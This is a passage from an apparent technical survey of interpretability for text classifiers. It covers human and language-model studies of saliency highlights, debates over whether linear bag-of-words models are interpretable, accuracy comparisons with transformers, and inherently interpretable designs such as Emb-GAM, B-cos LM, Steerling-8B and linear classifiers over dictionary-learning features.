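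The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other properties mattered too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones in the same shade.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.

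The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people's ratings partly reflect what they would have relied on themselves. One participant rated a coloured full stop 3 out of 7, unsure why punctuation would matter. People may therefore discount highlights that show a model relying on something strange, which are the ones a developer most needs to notice.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and once with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because the size of a bar doesn't depend on the word's length.

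Neighbouring words also change how people read a highlight. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used the same procedure with Wikipedia sentences and 100 participants. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. If the two words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's shade. With real SHAP scores, both effects still appeared, but they came from the word on the right within a phrase. Neighbouring words therefore seem to affect ratings, but it is hard to predict in which direction.

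These distortions are small compared with the effect of the shade. They matter most when two words have similar scores and a reader wants to know which counted more. They are unlikely to be the main reason people predict labels so badly, since participants in Arora and colleagues' study noticed the highlighted words and edited them.

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a list of top features even when they see every score correctly. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) gives an example from logistic regression with overlapping patterns instead of single words. For "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the contributions are +1.2 for a positive word ("better"), +0.5 for "hot sausages", −0.4 for "nothing" and −0.9 for "nothing" followed by a positive word. With a bias of −0.1, the log odds are 0.3,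 so the classifier labels the sentence positive.

"Better" is first in the list, but removing it lowers the log odds by only 0.3 because doing so also removes the −0.9 contribution. Removing "hot sausages" lowers them by 0.5 and changes the label. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore propose explanations that show which patterns support or oppose one another.

### Language models as readers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *ConSim* (2025) argues that this approximates human studies at a much larger scale and cites evidence that the two methods tend to reach similar conclusions. Highlighted words added little to prediction in the 2026 results, as in the older ones, but a language model may fail to use them for different reasons than a person does.

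Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of three language models that answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. They measured how much an explanation of the first answer increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

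| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The advantage of sentences over words is much larger than in Zafar and colleagues' experiments with people, and adding the word to the sentence reduced the gain. However, the task was question answering rather than classification, and an explanation might help GPT-5-mini work out the answer without giving it any information about the model. Hong and Roth found signs of this for the written reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and the same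 may be true of the benefit from highlighted sentences.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined this problem for text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They used four language models as readers and, like Hase and Bansal, chose test texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A reader that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers that saw only the task and the label names, without examples or explanations, scored above 0.7. To reach 0.7, a reader has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so many of the texts that misled the classifier apparently misled the language models too.

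Explanations otherwise had little effect. Showing the words that LIME ranked highest in the training examples gave a small but significant gain with one reader, Qwen 3.5. Two other readers also improved slightly with explanations, but Llama 3.1 did worse. On long film reviews, the readers gave the true label almost every time, whatever they had been shown. The clearest gains came on a dataset whose labels are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling the readers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

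Hiding the names of the labels, as *ConSim* does, forces a reader to learn from the examples, but an explanation can then help just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues tested this with a sham explanation that only named the predicted label, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it outperformed every real method of the same type. They recommend including a sham explanation in every such test, along with more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

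## Whether bag-of-words models are more interpretable

Developers often prefer a bag-of-words model to a transformer because they consider it easier to interpret. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can read every weight, and the words' contributions simply add up to the score.
2. A reader can therefore tell what drives the predictions.
3. The reader also learns what the words mean for the class.
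4. A transformer offers nothing equivalent.

The claim about reading and adding is true, with one small correction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, gives a common version of the claim, that the size and sign of a linear weight "directly indicate contribution". The contribution also depends on the word's value in the text. Once the model multiplies each weight by that value, the sum is exact for every possible text. The other three claims are about what people can do with the weights, so they don't follow from the arithmetic.

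### Rudin's defence

The best-known defence of interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a second model that explains a black box by imitating it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

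A surrogate can also agree with a model while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it. If COMPAS had been an interpretable model, people could have checked whether it had a term for race.

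Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations of a whole model. A statement such as "deleting 'great' from this review lowers the output by 0.4" can be exactly right for a transformer, because the developer can delete the word and check. But it describes only one edit to one review, whereas a linear model's weight for "great" applies to every review.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, but mainly for structured data with meaningful features. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. A count of the word "of" is not meaningful in the way that a person's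 age is.

Rudin does not count every linear model as interpretable. The model has to be useful to someone or respect what people know about the subject. For structured data, Rudin often measures interpretability by sparsity, because people can handle only about seven things at once. This is a good argument for calling a text classifier interpretable if it uses seven words, but it gives little support for doing so if the classifier uses 70,000.

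### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. One difficulty is that "transparent" can mean several things:

- A person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability).
- Each input, weight and step of the calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability).
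- People understand how the training behaves, for example whether it always reaches the same solution (algorithmic transparency).

Linear models have a clear advantage in training. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has exactly one best set of weights for a given dataset, whereas two training runs of BERT can produce models with quite different word scores. In practice, developers don't always reach the best weights. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that its linear support vector machine (SVM) did not fully converge during training. The best weights can also be unstable when the data change, as the hotel reviews showed.

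Decomposability depends on the other features in the model. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk. People at higher risk may be more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination could have a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A word's weight in a text classifier likewise has a precise meaning only relative to the other features.

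### A million weights

Simulatability is the hardest test for a bag-of-words model to pass. The newsgroup SVM of Arras and colleagues has 1.4 million weights, one for each combination of 70,631 words and 20 topics. Reading them at one per second would take almost ten 40-hour weeks. The linear models that Lin and colleagues trained on six collections of legal texts had between 50,000 and 15 million weights. The largest was about a seventh the size of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

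A single prediction is much easier to follow, because an e-mail with 300 distinct words uses only 300 of the weights for each label. But highlighting only a few words may still mislead. Suppose the ten highlighted words contribute +0.3 each, the largest contributions in the e-mail, and the other 290 contribute −0.015 each. The highlighted words add 3 to the log odds, and the rest subtract 4.35. With no bias, the log odds are −1.35, so the model labels the e-mail negative although every highlighted word counts as positive.

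The experiments with people also give little reason to think that readable weights make a model predictable, since seeing a linear model's coefficients did not help participants predict its labels.

Developers can still use a long list of weights to answer specific questions reliably, but they have to think of the questions first. For example, a developer who suspects that the newsgroup classifier relies on people's names can search the list for names and see how each one affects each topic's score in any future post. With a transformer, the developer would have to test each name in many posts and could still miss a context in which it matters.

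### What a short list costs

A developer can make a linear model small enough to remember by penalizing the absolute values of its weights, which sets the weights of most words to zero. The loss in accuracy depends on how many texts contain one of the remaining words.

Suppose each word in a sentiment model occurs in 5% of reviews, independently of the others. The model correctly classifies 90% of the reviews that contain at least one of its words and guesses on those that contain none.

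| Words in the model | Reviews with at least one of them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 62% |
| 50 | 92% | 87% |

These numbers are invented, and the loss of accuracy will be smaller if a few common words almost determine the label. It will probably be larger for short texts and for topics whose evidence is spread over many words. This problem doesn't arise in Rudin's examples, because every defendant has an age and a number of past crimes, but most reviews will contain none of the seven words a model uses, whichever seven are chosen.

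A short list can also be arbitrary. The penalty may keep "service" and remove "customer" even though "customer" would have worked just as well, and the reader cannot tell when this has happened.

### Meaningless strings and a transformer that counts

Additivity alone does not make a linear model understandable, because the reader also has to know what the inputs mean. Suppose each word in a 70,000-word linear model is replaced with a random string, so that "refund" becomes "xq7" in the vocabulary and in every text. The model still has the same weights and makes the same predictions, and its contributions still add up, but a reader who sees that "xq7" has a weight of −2.24 learns almost nothing. Like a bag-of-words model, a transformer usually takes ordinary words as inputs.

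Some real classifiers are partly like this. The linear model in *Baszta* uses strings of three to five characters as well as words and word pairs. In English, "refund" contains nine such strings, including "fun", which also occurs in "funny". Deleting "refund" would remove all nine along with the word itself, so its effect would be spread over at least ten weights, some shared with unrelated words.

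One advantage of the random strings is that nobody would invent a reason why "xq7" indicates a fake review. Familiar words help people understand a model but also encourage them to make up explanations, as with "Chicago".

If a transformer with 110 million parameters learned to count ten words, multiply the counts by fixed weights and add up the results, its individual parameters would be unreadable but its behaviour would be simple. Anyone with the ten weights and the bias could calculate its output by hand, which is impractical for the linear model with 70,000 words. Transformers are not additive in general, but one with a special first token could approximate this behaviour for texts up to a maximum length.

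It is hard to find out that the transformer works this way. If the ten-word formula matched the transformer's output on 10,000 random texts, the developer could be 95% confident that the formula fails on fewer than 0.03% of texts from the same source. The transformer might still respond differently to other kinds of text. A linear model doesn't require this testing, because its formula determines its output on every text. By Rudin's reasoning, a developer who found such a formula for the transformer should use it and discard the transformer.

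### What the words mean for the class

The claim that readers learn what words mean for the class is the weakest part of the argument. A suppressor such as "member" can have a large weight without being related to the label, and "caltech" revealed more about the dataset than about atheists. People without help also guessed the sign of puzzling words such as "problems" no better than chance. Rudin's defence does not depend on this claim, because Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works rather than how the world works.

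Acting on a correct association can also be dangerous. Lipton describes a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld that treatment from them.

A transformer has no fixed number per word that holds in every text, but it can still offer something similar to the weights of a bag-of-words model. The words of a linear surrogate helped people change BERT's label in almost a third of test reviews. A neural network also scored slightly higher than a linear SVM on Arras and colleagues' explanatory power index, although that index is a poor measure of faithfulness.

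### How much accuracy linear models give up

Interpretability should decide between two models only if both are accurate enough for the task. Lin and colleagues made a strong case in 2023 that linear models often are accurate enough. They trained linear SVMs on single words and compared them with published results for BERT on six legal collections. With a threshold adjusted for each label, the SVM was 10.6 points better on US Supreme Court opinions and 3.3 points better on EU laws. BERT was better on the other four collections, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. When they ran BERT themselves without special settings, it did worse than the SVM on almost every collection, partly because its input was limited to the first 512 tokens of each document.

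More recent comparisons favour transformers. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) compares a linear SVM on TF-IDF values with carefully tuned transformers. The survey now covers methods published up to May 2026. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Linear SVM | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 8 topics | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
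| News, 52 topics | 94.7 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 83.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 67.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Short film reviews, sentiment | 76.4 | 86.6 | 90.0 |

On the first news dataset, a developer would lose less than one percentage point by choosing the SVM, but on film reviews the SVM makes more than twice as many errors as DeBERTa. The survey also covers generative models, but mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the gap between the SVM and the best current models may be larger.

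Additivity does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. Scherp and colleagues include a neural network whose only input is word counts but which can combine them non-additively. It was never more than 0.8 points better than the SVM on these five datasets, so the transformers' advantage more likely comes from word order and from pretraining on other texts.

Linear models can also appear to match transformers because the transformers were poorly tuned. Published accuracies for BERT on the medical abstracts range from 60.5% to 73.5%, and one study reported only 76.1% on the film reviews, slightly below the SVM. This is a reason for caution about *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025), which notes that logistic regression on TF-IDF beat several BERT-like models in an earlier study. The paper adds that linear models do worse when training data is limited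 or some classes are rare.

*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports F1 scores of 89.3% for BERT and 87.0% for a linear SVM at recognising sensitive documents. BERT's input was limited to 256 tokens per document, so it might have done better with more of the text. The gap for Polish safety labels in *Baszta* was about four points. On text from a different source, both models did much worse than a third classifier, which scored 0.619, so a developer would have had little reason to choose either for such text.

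### Additive models with terms from a language model

If additivity costs little accuracy, a developer could keep it and improve the terms. Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, did this by using a language model to set the weights of words and phrases. Their collection of 8,530 film reviews contains 16,631 distinct words, 93,921 word pairs and 147,426 word triples. An ordinary linear model would need a separate weight for each, but 93% of the triples occur only once. Emb-GAM needs only one coefficient for each coordinate of an embedding, which is 768 for BERT:

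1. Split the text into words and short phrases.
2. Run each word or phrase through BERT on its own and average the resulting vectors into one embedding, $\phi(x_i)$.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the words and phrases in the text.
4. Train logistic regression on the sum.

The log odds are then

$$z = b + \sum_i w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$$

so each word or phrase makes a fixed contribution, $w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$, wherever it occurs. After training, the developer can store these numbers in a dictionary and stop using BERT, or keep BERT to compute weights for phrases that were not in the training data.

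The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle column is for the better of two ordinary additive models, one using counts and the other using TF-IDF values, with the phrase length chosen by cross-validation.

| Dataset | Emb-GAM | Best ordinary additive model | Emb-GAM, single words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, sentiment | 92.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 81.6 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
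| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.9 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Tweets, emotions | 89.5 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.2 |

Emb-GAM was clearly better on three of the five datasets, but with single words it had little or no advantage, so the gain came from phrases. The gain also depended on fine-tuning BERT for the task first. Without fine-tuning, accuracy on financial news was 84.1%, slightly below the ordinary models. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews come from the same collection as the survey's short film reviews, on which BERT reached 86.6% with a different split, so Emb-GAM seems to close about half the gap between the ordinary models and BERT.

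Phrases also let an additive model represent negation. In a version trained on words and pairs, "not very" had a strongly negative weight and "without resorting" a strongly positive one. But the terms overlap, so the weight of "very" doesn't predict the effect of deleting it. Deleting "very" from "not very good" removes the terms for "very", "not very" and "very good" and adds one for "not good". The dictionary is also much longer than a list of words, and the developer cannot trace a phrase's weight to counts in the training data, because the weight depends on what BERT has learned.

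### Networks whose word scores add up

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, keep the transformer but change its calculations so that it produces its own word scores. An ordinary network layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a bias. A B-cos layer has no bias and computes

$$\hat{w}^{\top}x \times |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. The cosine is close to 1 or −1 if the input points along the same line as the weights, and close to 0 if it is nearly perpendicular to them. When $B$ is 1.5, the extra factor is 0.95 for a cosine of 0.9 but only 0.32 for a cosine of 0.1. The layer therefore responds weakly to inputs that do not match its weights, which encourages the network to rely on a few clear patterns.

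If the network has no biases, its output for a text can be written as $W(x)x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Each token's share of this product is its score, and the scores add up exactly to the output, as in a linear model. Unlike in a linear model, deleting a word also changes $W(x)$ for the remaining words, so the scores do not necessarily predict how the output changes when the text changes.

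Wang and colleagues convert a pretrained BERT by replacing its layers and then fine-tuning it on the task. Accuracy on long film reviews fell from 94.1% to 91.0%. They describe the loss on news topics and hate speech as about one point, but their detailed results for hate speech show a fall from 80.8% to 78.6%.

The B-cos model's own scores look much more faithful than attributions for ordinary BERT. Their comprehensiveness on long film reviews was 74.2, compared with 58.3 for the best attribution method on BERT, though comprehensiveness is a poor way to compare two different models. A fairer test compares two methods on the same B-cos model. On hate speech, the model's own scores had a comprehensiveness of 59.7, against 44.9 for gradient times input, which is often a weak method.

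Another test joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the text from that class. The B-cos model did best on news and hate speech, but on film reviews it scored 70.4, slightly below the 71.3 of sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT. Five annotators also found the B-cos highlights easier to understand and agreed with them more, but such ratings have poorly predicted whether highlights help people. The B-cos model has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.08 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.8 for LIME and 37 for sampled Shapley values.

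Raising $B$ concentrates the scores on fewer words, which makes the highlight simpler but can make the classifier worse. Among hate speech examples containing the word "black", 49% had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of these examples positive, while the B-cos model labelled 57% positive with $B$ at 1.5 and 74% with $B$ at 2.5. The highlights may help a developer notice this bias, but raising $B$ to simplify them also increased the bias.

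### Attributions that have to predict interventions

A more ambitious approach is to train a language model from the start so that its explanations can be tested. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require an attribution to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If the attribution implies that masking a word will change the model's output by $\hat{\Delta}$, and the actual change is $\Delta$, then

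$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

has to hold for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The training must also have included changes of this kind, so that the model's response to a masked text is not a reaction to an unfamiliar input. In addition, the features named in an explanation must take part in the computation, have accurate descriptions and account for a minimum share of the output.

They built an eight-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B, which learned to fill in masked tokens throughout its training. Before the output layer, it expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, such as a subject or a style of writing. Over 33,000 concepts have names and descriptions, and about three times as many are unnamed ones that the model learned by itself. The score for each possible output token is then

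$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho$$

where $\phi_c$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho$ is a remainder that no concept explains. This last step is additive in the same way as a bag-of-words model, but it adds up concepts instead of words. The equation is exact, but a transformer still decides which concepts are present, so it doesn't show how the words in a text led to them.

Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88% of the output, measured by the size of the contributions. The share a person could read is smaller, because the 88% includes the unnamed concepts. A language model rated how well the words most strongly linked to the named concepts matched the concepts' descriptions, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

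Madsen and colleagues score input words using integrated gradients, with mask tokens as the baseline. The model was trained with mask tokens, which solves one problem with removal tests, but the blends of mask and word embeddings along the path did not occur in training. Integrated gradients can also disagree with the effect of masking one word, as in the example where either "great" or "excellent" was enough. The paper's four interpretability measures are all about concepts, so they do not test whether the word scores meet the requirement to predict the effects of interventions.

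Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, all four interpretability measures improved as training computation increased. The benchmarks test general language ability, however, and do not compare Steerling-8B with a linear text classifier.

### Linear classifiers over learned features

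Developers can also look for readable features in an existing language model and train a linear classifier on them. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Dictionary learning breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. They trained logistic regression on these features to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, and penalized the absolute values of the classifier's weights to keep the number of features small.

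The feature classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the activations, which aren't readable. They did slightly better on some artificial datasets but slightly worse in one test on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the feature classifiers scored 0.96 and the activation classifiers 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

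The weights also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as the length of a text or the use of italics. The weight alone could have meant that the feature was a suppressor, but Bricken and colleagues found it active in 10 to 15% of the examples in three artificial datasets, and mostly in the harmless examples, so it was associated with the label there. Removing it and retraining made no difference on prompts written by people, which suggests that the association came from how the artificial data was made. The feature grouped different wordings of the same kind of instruction, whereas a list of words could have shown "italics" and "abstract" separately.

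Bricken and colleagues present this work as preliminary, and it covers only one task. Smaller decision trees built on the features were easier to understand but less accurate. A classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the features did not explain performed about as well as the others, so much of the relevant information was also available outside the readable features. The features may also be unstable. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which dictionary learning found different features when the random seed changed, and random versions matched trained ones on some tests. A linear classifier over such features has readable weights, but the reader must trust the descriptions of what the features mean, whereas anyone can check whether a word occurs in a text.
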